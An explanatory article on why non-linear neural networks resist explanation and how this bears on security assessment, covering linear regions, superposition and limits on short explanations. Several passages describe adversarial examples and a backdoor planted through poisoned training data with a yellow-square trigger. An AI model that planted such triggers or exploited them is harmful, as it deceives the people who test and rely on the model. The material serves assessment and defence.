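# Non-linear models: why their outputs are hard to explain, and what that means for security assessment

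## Model functions, explanations and security assessment

A machine-learning model takes inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the figures in a loan application, and computes an output, such as a label or a score. A trained model's mapping from inputs to outputs is called its model function. In neural networks, the kind of model behind most current artificial intelligence, this function is non-linear, and people often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. This makes it harder to judge whether a system built around the model will withstand attack. How much harder depends on what exactly "non-linear", "explain" and "secure" mean.

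### Linear and non-linear functions

The function f = 3a + 2b is linear. Each input has a fixed weight, and the effects add up. Raising a by one raises f by three, whatever the values of a and b. At a = 4 and b = 1, the output is 14. Compared with setting both inputs to zero, a contributes 12 and b contributes 2, which fully explains the output.

In a non-linear function, the effect of an input can depend on its own value and on the other inputs. In g = a × b, for example, raising a by one adds b to the output. The output therefore rises by 2 when b is 2, stays the same when b is 0, and falls when b is negative, so no single number can serve as the weight of a.

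Neural networks get their non-linearity from a very small ingredient. Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), written max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units and an output are enough for an example:

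- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- output = h₁ + h₂

With a = 5 and b = 2, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3. With a = 2 and b = 5, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 3 and the output is again 3. The network computes the distance between its two inputs. Raising a by one increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second, although the weights are the same. Without the ReLU, the two sums would cancel and the output would be zero for every input.

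This network is non-linear but easy to explain, so non-linearity alone does not make a model inexplicable. However, somebody chose its weights by hand, with a purpose in mind, and nobody does that for a network of useful size. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021), a white paper that grew out of a Berlin workshop on auditing AI, says that such networks often have more than 100 million adjustable parameters. Large language models have billions.

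Training sets these parameters. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors led by the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, describes the standard procedure. The weights start at random values. The developer feeds training data through the network, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce that gap, and the cycle repeats. The developer chooses the data, the loss function, the arrangement of the units and a few other settings. Berghoff and colleagues add that no standardised procedure governs these choices, which rest on the developer's intuition and experience.

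A trained model's specification exists only implicitly, in the examples that the developer collected. Nobody writes down the rule for getting from input to output, or what each unit in the model is for. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, where engineers put their intentions into the code and a debugger can retrace how the program arrived at a result.

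### Explanations, and two kinds of attack

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, or of how it behaves, that a person can follow. For the small network above, "the output is the distance between a and b" is a faithful explanation, meaning that it matches what the network computes. "The output goes up with a" is not faithful, although it would pass any test that only used inputs where a is larger than b.

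If a model is simple enough to read, people can explain its outputs directly from its function. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to look directly at the mapping function of an interpretable model, and to use supplementary tools for a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot read. These tools produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model. One such tool, LIME, feeds the model many inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to the records for a person to read. Berghoff and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the method samples the inputs and fits the simpler model. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be clear without being faithful to the original model.

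Many of these methods produce an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a share of the output. The 12 and the 2 in the linear example are an attribution. For an image, the features are pixels, and the shares usually appear as a heat map. The white paper describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses until attributions revealed that it relied on a copyright tag in the pictures.

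An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. The standard example is a traffic sign with a few stickers on it, which a driver still reads correctly but an image classifier does not. Steimers and Schneider cite an experiment in which such stickers worked at a high rate on physical signs. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another.

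A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to the training data, all labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the usual tests, but anyone who knows about the trigger can make it misclassify a stop sign by putting a yellow square on it.

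### Security and safety

A security assessment is an evidence-based judgement of whether a system keeps its required properties under attack. Specialists usually sort those properties into confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker might violate these in a face-recognition system by, respectively, recovering its training photographs, getting it to accept the wrong face, or degrading it until it is useless.

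A security assessment depends on its threat model, the set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what he can do. An attacker who can only put stickers on real signs has a harder job than one who can edit the digital image, because the stickers have to work from several angles. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares transparency in computer security and in AI, treats the threat model as part of a system's specification. It also warns that what "security" should mean varies so much with context that a full specification is often unachievable.

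Because the attacker picks the input, the assessor has to consider the worst case, which is the most damaging input that anyone can find. A classifier that gets 99.9 per cent of ordinary photographs right performs very well on average, but that accuracy does not show how it will handle a photograph that an attacker has prepared.

Safety concerns harm that nobody intends, such as harm from rain on a camera lens, a worn cable or a situation the designers overlooked. The same weakness in a model can matter for both safety and security. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) considers a neural network that detects dangerous ground faults in a power grid from voltage and current measurements. It judges an attack with adversarial data extremely unlikely because of the effort required, and therefore proposes checking the network only against noisy measurements. This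 is a reasonable safety decision, but a security assessor would want to know who might think the effort worthwhile, because determined attackers have targeted power grids before.

German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. Spiekermann notes that Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish also use a single word. *Security Culture*, an essay by an English speaker from Goethe University Frankfurt, explains that a "security risk" in English implies that somebody is transgressing, whereas a wet floor is merely unsafe.

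The German word *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, which matters here because much of the literature on auditing AI comes from German institutions. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a cyber-security agency, translates *sicher* as "secure". Its German slides (BSI, 2025) refer to test methods for "nachweisbar sichere" AI systems, where its English slides (BSI, 2023) use "secure". Steimers and Schneider work at an institute for occupational safety and health, and they treat attacks mainly as another way a machine can become unsafe. Poretschkin and colleagues combine "safety and security" in a single dimension of their catalogue. Readers who encounter the claim that nobody can demonstrate the *Sicherheit* of a neural network need to know which meaning is intended, because tests with random noise help assess safety but provide little evidence about security.

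### The claim in three steps

The claim under examination runs as follows:

1. The model function is non-linear.
2. Therefore people cannot explain its outputs, or cannot explain them uniquely.
3. Therefore nobody can reliably assess the security of the system.

Berghoff and colleagues come close to making this whole argument, though in separate places and with other causes mixed in. In their opening chapter, they describe the inner workings of neural networks as very hard for humans to interpret because of "highly interconnected non-linear processing elements and their huge input and state spaces". In a later chapter, they make the stronger claim that it is "mostly impossible for a human to interpret their functioning". They attribute this to huge parameter and input spaces and a non-intuitive relation between structure and function, and no longer mention non-linearity. They also acknowledge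 in a footnote that even linear models and decision trees may be unreadable in practice if they are large enough. On this evidence, size contributes at least as much as non-linearity to making models hard to interpret.

The white paper concluded in May 2021 that there were no generally applicable criteria and tools for rigorously demonstrating that an AI system has a sufficiently low probability of error. (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, three of its authors, had surveyed the vulnerabilities of such systems the year before.) The difficulty of explaining the models is only one reason for this conclusion. Testers can also try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and no known defence reliably stopped an attacker who adapts to it. Explanation matters most directly to security in the case of backdoors, which the white paper describes as hard to detect once inserted partly because people cannot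 interpret the models.

Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, fits the three-step claim less well. Berghoff and colleagues report that standard software for such proofs works poorly on large networks because of their non-linearity. These proofs do not require an explanation that a person can follow, so non-linearity hinders the assessor directly rather than by making outputs hard to explain. The claim's conclusion might therefore be right even if the argument for it is wrong.

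To make assessment more feasible, the white paper recommends narrowing the task, limiting the model's complexity, giving auditors access to the model and its data, and building structured arguments that link each claim about the system to evidence. It also acknowledges that AI technology may prove unsuitable for some uses.

In their section on transparency and explainability, Steimers and Schneider write that deep neural networks are "usually almost impossible for a human to explain" because they can become particularly complex. They do not give non-linearity as a reason there. Earlier, they describe neural networks as hard to explain and as sometimes showing "unexpected behaviour due to their nonlinear nature". The most natural reading ties non-linearity to the unexpected behaviour and leaves open whether it also makes the networks hard to explain.

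Steimers and Schneider say only that a system with low transparency "can pose risks" for security, as it can for fairness and accountability. This claim concerns transparency, which they define as the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about a system. Explainability, by contrast, means expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans understand. One could publish everything about a large network, including its weights, and still have no explanation of its outputs, and Steimers and Schneider note that high transparency does not always bring high explainability. They do not claim that the security of an unexplained system cannot be assessed. They even suggest that explainable AI may not be a prime concern for functional safety, though they ask for a documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is. Non-linearity may also sometimes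 help defend a system. In their section on attacks, they report an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that switching to models with non-linear components makes adversarial examples less of a threat, though it requires more computing.

Other sources differ in how strongly they link explanation to assurance. BSI sets a very high standard, naming "fully understanding the decision-making process of a system" as the objective for secure use. Schnitzer and colleagues make a more modest claim, listing lack of explainability among 24 hazards because it can keep developers from noticing faults in the data or the model. On safety, a document on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, finds that opaque decision-making and the lack of a specification together make hazard analysis "very difficult".

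Experts disagree about whether lack of interpretability is a serious problem in itself. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, one participant commented that it leaves people extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks. Another did not believe that it was in itself a risk with meaningful societal implications. These views may be closer than they seem, since a lack of explanations could do little direct harm but still hide faults that do a great deal of harm.

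A short label for the middle step, "uniquely non-explainable", is also ambiguous. It can mean "not explainable in a unique way" or "not explainable at all". German distinguishes the two by word order, with *nicht eindeutig erklärbar* for the former and *eindeutig nicht erklärbar*, something like "clearly not explainable", for the latter. Neither the white paper nor Steimers and Schneider's section on explainability uses the label. IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI*, an entry in the company's list of AI risks, shows how easily the possibilities are mixed together by stating that explanations might be "difficult, imprecise, or not possible to obtain".

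The little distance network illustrates the weaker reading. At a = 5 and b = 2 the output is 3. One explanation is that a is three too high, another that b is three too low. Both are accurate, but each attributes the output entirely to a different input, and nothing in the network favours either. Yet nobody would call this network inexplicable. A network with 100 million weights presents a different problem. The full list of its weights and sums accounts faithfully for every output, but no person could follow it. When explanations conflict, an assessor needs a reason to prefer one, or a finding that holds under all of them. When the full account is too long to read, the assessor needs a shorter one that is still faithful, or evidence of another kind. Both readings therefore need examining, and establishing one does not establish the other.

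## How non-linearity makes a model hard to read

The distance network has only two units, so a person can check every case by hand. A network with many such units computes a function that nobody can follow, because the effect of one input depends on the others and layers multiply each other's effects. An explanation that is exact for one input may fail for a neighbouring one, and a single unit may help represent many concepts.

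### Interaction between inputs

Suppose a staircase light has two switches, a and b, and is on when exactly one of them is up. With 1 for up or on and 0 for down or off, the light's output is the exclusive-or of a and b. Raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if b is 0 and subtracts 1 if b is 1. When both settings of b are equally common, the average effect of a is zero, even though flipping a changes the output every time.

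No linear function can compute exclusive-or. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when only one input is 1, so both weights must be 1. The function then outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, but the correct output is 0. The distance network can compute exclusive-or without modification, because the distance between two inputs that are each 0 or 1 is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

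An assessor who ranked inputs by their average effect would put both switches last, although an attacker who controls either one controls the light. Changing one input at a time from a fixed starting point is not much better. With both switches down, flipping either one appears to add 1 to the output, so the assessor would wrongly expect the light to be on when both are up.

Exclusive-or extends to any number of inputs, giving 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows 19 of 20 inputs still cannot tell what the output is. More generally, a linear model with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 weights to read, while a non-linear function of the same inputs can have a separate effect for each of 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples, and larger groups. A trained model presumably relies on a small fraction of these effects, but its weights do not make clear which.

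### Stacking layers

Most networks pass their inputs through several layers of units, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. If the layers are linear, a single layer could do the same computation as the whole stack. For example, a layer that computes 3x + 1, followed by one that computes 2y + 5, gives 6x + 7. Ten linear layers of 1,000 units each, on 1,000 inputs, contain ten million weights. Multiplying the layers together gives one table of a million weights, one for each pair of input and output.

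Non-linear layers do not collapse in this way. The tent map is a small example:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1

A tent-shaped function needs two ReLU units. Up to x = 1/2, the second unit is off and the output is 2x. Beyond that, the second unit is on and the output is 2 − 2x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same map produces two peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) covers the range again in reverse, which produces the second peak. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Telgarsky used this argument in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) to show that k applications of any such one-peaked function give 2^(k−1) peaks.

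Ten copies in a row use 20 hidden units. Their graph has 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. Inputs of 0, 1/1,024 and 2/1,024 give outputs of 0, 1 and 0, so a shift of about 0.001 in the input can move the output across its entire range.

A shallow network needs many more units to do the same. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the graph of a ReLU network along any straight line has at most (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … pieces, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of units in its layers. To reach 1,024 pieces, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units, and one with two hidden layers needs at least 62. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Telgarsky's theorem also rules out close approximations by small shallow networks, and that it covers boosted decision trees as well as neural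 networks.

The repeated tent map shows what is possible, but it is a poor guide to ordinary networks. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise to the weights and constants of a closely related sawtooth network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was enough to destroy much of the sawtooth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) also argues that the construction is small only if one counts units. Its complexity, when measured by the size of the weights, grows exponentially with the number of copies, whatever the depth of the network. Making each tent less than half as high removes all the extra peaks. At 0.4 times the original height, for instance, the output of the first copy never exceeds 0.4, so the second copy uses only its rising side, and ten copies produce a single hump about 0.05 high.

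*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) says that small changes to a model's input may cause huge differences in its output because the model is non-linear. The tent map shows that this can happen, but linear functions can be sensitive too. If a linear function has 10,000 inputs and every weight is 1 or −1, an attacker can move the output by 10 by shifting each input by 0.001, up or down according to the sign of its weight. However, a linear function responds to a given change in the same way everywhere, so measuring the response at one point is enough. For the ten-fold tent map, the response at one point does not tell us the response at a point 0.001 away.

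### Exact explanations with a short reach

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so it computes a linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes one such function. The distance network has two linear regions, one on each side of the line where a equals b.

Every output of a ReLU network therefore has an exact local explanation that is straightforward to find. Running the input through the network shows which units are on. Deleting the rest and multiplying out the remaining weights gives one weight per input feature. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) also compute the boundaries of the region where these weights apply, by writing down the inequality that keeps each unit in its current state.

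However, such an explanation may apply to very few other inputs. For the ten-fold tent map at x = 0.0005, the exact explanation is that the output is 1,024 times x. This stops being true just below x = 0.001, where the output starts to fall. (Local surrogate models, such as those that LIME fits, face the same limit.)

Large language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they do not divide neatly into linear regions. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) still rewrote their computation for a given text as a linear map, by holding certain internal quantities fixed at the values they take for that text. The linear map reproduced the models' output with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision, and Golden applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

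This result is limited because Golden's maps leave out how the fixed quantities depend on the text. In the product g = a × b, with a = 3 and b = 2, holding b fixed gives an output of 2a. This produces the right answer, 6, but hides the fact that b also matters. Golden points out that each map is accurate only for the text he computed it for and is not guaranteed to be accurate for nearby text. The maps are also large. For one model with three billion parameters, the map contains a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers for each word or word fragment in the input. Golden did find that a few directions in each table account for most of its effect, and that some of them correspond to recognisable words. For a prompt about a bridge in Marin, these included "bridge" and likely next words such as "most".

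### How many regions trained networks have

If a network had only a dozen linear regions, an assessor could read the formula for each one. The number of regions depends on how the network's units divide the input space. Each unit in the first layer divides it along a straight boundary, and units in later layers divide it along boundaries that bend wherever they meet a boundary from an earlier layer. Gaines and Bi give an example with two inputs. Three units in the first layer divide the plane into seven regions, and one unit in the second layer cuts six of those in two, making 13.

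A network whose weights are all zero has one region. Each unit has two states, so a network with N units can have at most 2^N combinations of states. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) states that, between these limits, the maximum number of regions typically grows polynomially with the width of the layers and exponentially with the number of layers and inputs. Counting the regions of a particular network exactly is usually infeasible. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient method. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is that hard under most definitions of a region.

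For several years, research concentrated on the maximum number of pieces a network could have. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick studied typical networks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, and counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to the number of units throughout training. By that rule, a typical network of 20 units would have about 20 pieces along a line, compared with 1,024 for the ten-fold tent map. A network produces many more pieces than units only if its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along the line. This requires very large weights or weights that fit together precisely, which random starting values and ordinary training tend not to produce.

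In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the argument to the whole input space. With d inputs and N units, where N is much larger than d, they expect an average of about N^d / d! regions, however many layers the units form. Here d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d, so a network with 96 units and two inputs should have about 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions. They trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task for which more regions should help, and the number still never exceeded a small multiple of this estimate.

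Gaines and Bi have since made exact counts for small trained networks. The table compares the estimate with their average counts for networks with 16 units in each layer.

| Hidden layers | Units | Estimate, 4 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs | Estimate, 5 inputs | Counted, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,731 | 2,517 | 8,738 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 43,691 | 42,243 | 279,620 | about 269,000 |
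| 3 | 48 | 221,184 | about 223,000 | 2,123,366 | about 1,780,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 699,051 | about 624,000 | 8,947,849 | about 5,030,000 |

The estimate agrees well with the counts, which are far below 2^64 but still far too large for anyone to read all the formulas. Five million formulas describe a network with 64 units and five inputs, which is tiny by practical standards. Gaines and Bi also tried a network with 128 units that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs. They stopped the search after eight million regions because a complete count was not feasible. The estimate for that network is about 1.8 trillion regions.

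The numbers are larger for images. When a network has a single hidden layer with no more units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's formula gives 2^N regions for N units, which is the theoretical maximum. A layer of 64 units on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image produces about 18 quintillion regions. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so nearly all of these regions contain none of them. "Surprisingly few" is relative to the theoretical maximum, and the number of regions can still be far too large for anyone to read the model region by region.

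The number of regions can also overstate how complicated a function is. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many neighbouring regions in trained networks have similar linear functions, in which case one approximate explanation could cover all of them. A harder task doesn't necessarily produce more regions either. When Qi and colleagues gave small networks increasingly difficult sets of random labels, the number of regions fell sharply, and in the hardest cases the networks failed to separate the classes. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number rose slightly with difficulty until training broke down. A low count may mean that a network is simple, or that it has failed to learn its task.

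For security, the location of the regions probably matters more than their number. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) tracked the density of regions in image classifiers as they were trained for far longer than usual. Late in training, the regions around the training images grew larger, and the boundaries between regions crowded together near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Over the same period, the networks became more resistant to adversarial examples. The "always" in the title is too strong, because the effect did not occur in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training. Where the effect does occur, local explanations should hold over a wider range around ordinary inputs than near the decision boundary, which is where an attacker has to take an input to change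 its label.

### One unit, many concepts

Some units in a network stand for a single concept. In a network that recognises cars, for example, one unit might detect wheels and another windows. If every unit were like this, an assessor could follow the network fairly easily without all these formulas. But according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), such units seem to be rare in large language models. The paper's explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. (Researchers usually call these concepts "features", a word that can also mean the inputs.) In the paper's experiments, small ReLU networks did this when each concept was present in only a few inputs.

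A simplified version with five concepts and two units shows how the packing works. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length 1 from a central point, and the five arrows are 72 degrees apart. The network stores a concept by setting its two units to the horizontal and vertical position of the arrow's tip. To read a concept back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that concept's arrow. If only concept 1 is present, the readings are 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.32 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.68 for concept 1 and zero for the rest. This non-linear step makes the packing usable by removing the interference.

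Neither unit has a meaning of its own in this arrangement. For example, if the first arrow is horizontal, the horizontal unit has the value 0.31 for both concept 2 and concept 5. The scheme also fails when certain concepts occur together. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to one that points in the direction of concept 2. After the subtraction and the ReLU, concept 2 has a reading of 0.30 even though it is absent, and all the others, including concepts 1 and 3, have a reading of zero. This seldom matters if concepts 1 and 3 rarely occur together, but an attacker can choose an input that contains both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that researchers have proposed to explain by superposition, and notes that questions about superposition in trained networks remain open.

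*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible reason why a unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. Another possible reason is the randomness of the starting weights. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights can leave a network with such units after training, even when it has more units than concepts.

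### Readable non-linear models and unreadable linear ones

Some non-linear functions are easy to explain and some linear ones are hard, so non-linearity by itself does not make a model unreadable.

The ten-fold tent map has 1,024 pieces, but one sentence describes it completely: multiply x by 512, take the distance to the nearest whole number, and double it. For x = 0.3 this gives 153.6, which is 0.4 away from 154, so the output is 0.8. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, can thus be small even when the function has very many linear regions. The function is still very sensitive to its input. Changing x from 0.3 to 0.301 lowers the output from 0.8 to about 0.22. An attacker can therefore push the output almost anywhere with a tiny change to the input, even though a person can understand the function perfectly.

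A small decision tree is also non-linear. Suppose a bank declines anyone who earns less than 30,000 euros, declines anyone else whose debts exceed half their income, and approves the rest. The output jumps at each threshold, and the effect of debt depends on income, yet customers could apply the rule themselves. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel recommend decision trees and rule lists as models that are inherently easier to interpret. They reported in 2020 that these models outperformed neural networks in most cases on tabular data, as in finance or health care, but could not compete in recognising images or speech. A tree is readable only while it is small, because a tree with 20 questions in a row can have more than a million different endings.

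A linear model with 5,000 inputs, by contrast, has no interactions and only one region. Its exact explanation is a list of 5,000 contributions that add up to the output. If ten of them make up most of the total, a person can read those ten and ignore the rest. If all of them are about the same size, the top ten account for only about 0.2 per cent of the total, and no short list explains the output accurately. An assessor can still calculate exactly how far an attacker could change the output, without understanding what the model does. If the attacker can shift each input by at most 0.01, the largest possible change is 0.01 times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

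The same comparison can be made at a realistic size with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 135 million parameters that Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel use as an example. It takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and gives a score for each of 1,000 classes. A purely linear model for the same task would need more parameters, about 150 million weights, one for each combination of colour value and class. But the same weights would apply to every photograph, and the assessor could find the worst case by simple arithmetic. These are roughly the advantages that a non-linear model lacks, because the effect of each input depends on the others, and exact local explanations hold only in the neighbourhood for which they were computed.

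Size and non-linearity also reinforce each other. The layers of a linear network collapse into one, so without non-linearity there would be no reason to build a deep network. In a non-linear network, each layer can add new interactions and new regions. Even LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, has about 60,000 parameters. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel attribute the difficulty of reading networks to their huge parameter space, but that space would be much less of an obstacle if the network were linear.

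Training also makes a model harder to read. The tent map is easy to describe because someone designed it as ten identical copies of a simple step, and the repetition is visible in its weights. Training follows no such design and does not assign one concept to each unit. A trained network could compute something equally simple without this being visible in its weights. An assessor who finds no short explanation therefore cannot conclude from that alone that none exists.

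## Explanations that are too long to follow

Every trained model has at least one complete and faithful explanation, which consists of its weights and the instructions for using them. Anyone who carried out the instructions by hand would get the same outputs as the model. For a large model, nobody could do this, or even read all the weights. Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a person reading English prose at normal speed, day and night, would read about four billion bits a year. A language model with seven billion parameters is very small by current standards, yet it takes up 28 billion bits even if its developers round each weight to four bits. Reading it would take seven years. Nobody could memorise it either, since the record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

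Even a model short enough to read can be hard to explain. LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, has 60,000 parameters, or about 1.9 million bits at 32 bits each. A person could read them in about four hours at the same speed, but would presumably still not know why the network mistakes a particular 4 for a 9. That reader needs a shorter but faithful explanation. Two recent papers try to prove limits on how short such an explanation can be.

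### The shortest program for a function

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. It is low for the ten-fold tent map and high for a table of random answers, because hardly any such table has a program much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, since a program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter is included. A network's complexity is at most the size of its weights plus a short program that runs it, and for LeNet-5 the weights take about 1.9 million bits.

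Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model function, and measures its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that any explanation of a given length can achieve:

ε(k) = the smallest value of E(f, g) among all functions g with K(g) ≤ k

Here f is the model function, g is the explanation, K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, and E measures how much f and g differ, either on average or in the worst case.

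The bank's decision tree from the previous section, which checks an applicant's income and then their debts, shows how this works. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, the bank rejects 300 for earning too little and another 100 for having too much debt, and approves the other 600. The explanation "the bank approves everyone" is wrong for 400 applicants, an average error of 40 per cent. Adding the income rule reduces the average error to 10 per cent, and adding the debt rule reduces it to zero. The worst-case error, however, does not improve until the explanation is complete, because both shorter explanations are wrong for some applicants.

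Rao's complexity gap theorem generalises this. If the Kolmogorov complexity of an explanation is lower than that of the model by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model function. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

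The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees very little. An explanation that is wrong for one input in a billion satisfies it, and that input could still matter for security because an attacker may know about it. For example, someone might say that the stop-sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor goes by the shape and lettering of the sign. This is right for every ordinary photograph but wrong for the ones the attacker will use. The explanation omits "unless there is a yellow square on it" because nobody has found the backdoor, not because those few words would make it too long.

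Rao also derives a trilemma for regulators, according to which no framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The derivation relies on a minimum error equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model answers yes or no and error is measured by the worst case, this minimum is also the largest possible error, so the trilemma holds for any such model that is too complex for people to understand. If a model outputs a score, the smallest difference may be a rounding step, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation that comes close enough to every score that nobody would mind the difference. The trilemma is also much weaker if error is averaged over all cases, because one wrong answer in a billion then hardly counts.

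### Most functions have no short description

Nearly all yes/no functions of ten inputs, each 0 or 1, need a description almost as long as the full table of their answers. The inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and a function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2^1024 functions. The number of programs with at most 1,000 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^1000, or 2^1001 − 1, and each program computes at most one function. These programs therefore compute fewer than one in 2^23 of the functions, or about one in 8.4 million.

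Even if some errors are allowed, most functions have no very short description. A random function agrees with any fixed description on about half of the 1,024 combinations, and only very rarely on three-quarters of them. Rao's method shows that fewer than one function in 10,000 agrees with even one description of 170 bits or less on three-quarters of the combinations. Rao claims that the error stays at a quarter or more for descriptions nearly as long as the table, but the proof only covers lengths up to about 18 per cent of the table, and the claim is false for much longer descriptions. For example, a description that stores three-quarters of the answers, and gives the more common of the remaining answers for all the other combinations, is wrong for at most one combination in eight.

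This argument has little bearing on trained models, because they are not random functions. Consider a network the size of LeNet-5 that classifies images of 784 black or white pixels by whether they show a 7. Its weights take up about two million bits, which are enough to specify its output for every possible image. Specifying a typical yes/no function of 784 such pixels takes about 2^784 bits, a number with 237 digits. Any network that fits on a computer is therefore far simpler than a typical function of its inputs. Learning depends on this simplicity, because a random function's outputs on the training images are unrelated to its outputs on new images.

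Two million bits is still far too long for an explanation. The counting argument shows that many functions have no short explanation, but it does not show whether any particular trained model computes such a function.

### Smooth functions of many inputs

Rao also studies functions that cannot change too quickly, which are closer to real models. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that moving the input by any distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. Many neural networks are Lipschitz continuous, although L may be very large.

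A simple way to explain such a function approximately is to scale every input to lie between 0 and 1, divide the space of inputs into a grid of equal cells, and record the function's value at the centre of each cell. The explanation of an output is then the value recorded for the cell that contains the input. With d inputs and m divisions along each one, no point is further than √d / (2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L × √d / (2m). The table shows how many cells this takes when L is 1.

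| Inputs | Cells for an error of at most 0.1 | Cells for an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 6,436,343 |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1,100 trillion |

The length of this explanation is roughly (L / δ)^d for an error of δ, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, but only as a power of the accuracy when d is fixed. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain, but the grid is only one way of writing an explanation, and another might be much shorter. For example, a function that always outputs 5 is also Lipschitz continuous, and it can be explained in a few words regardless of the number of inputs. Rao also gives a minimum length for explanations of all Lipschitz continuous functions, but this constant function is a counterexample. Even if the minimum were correct, it would grow only in proportion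 to the number of inputs, rather than exponentially.

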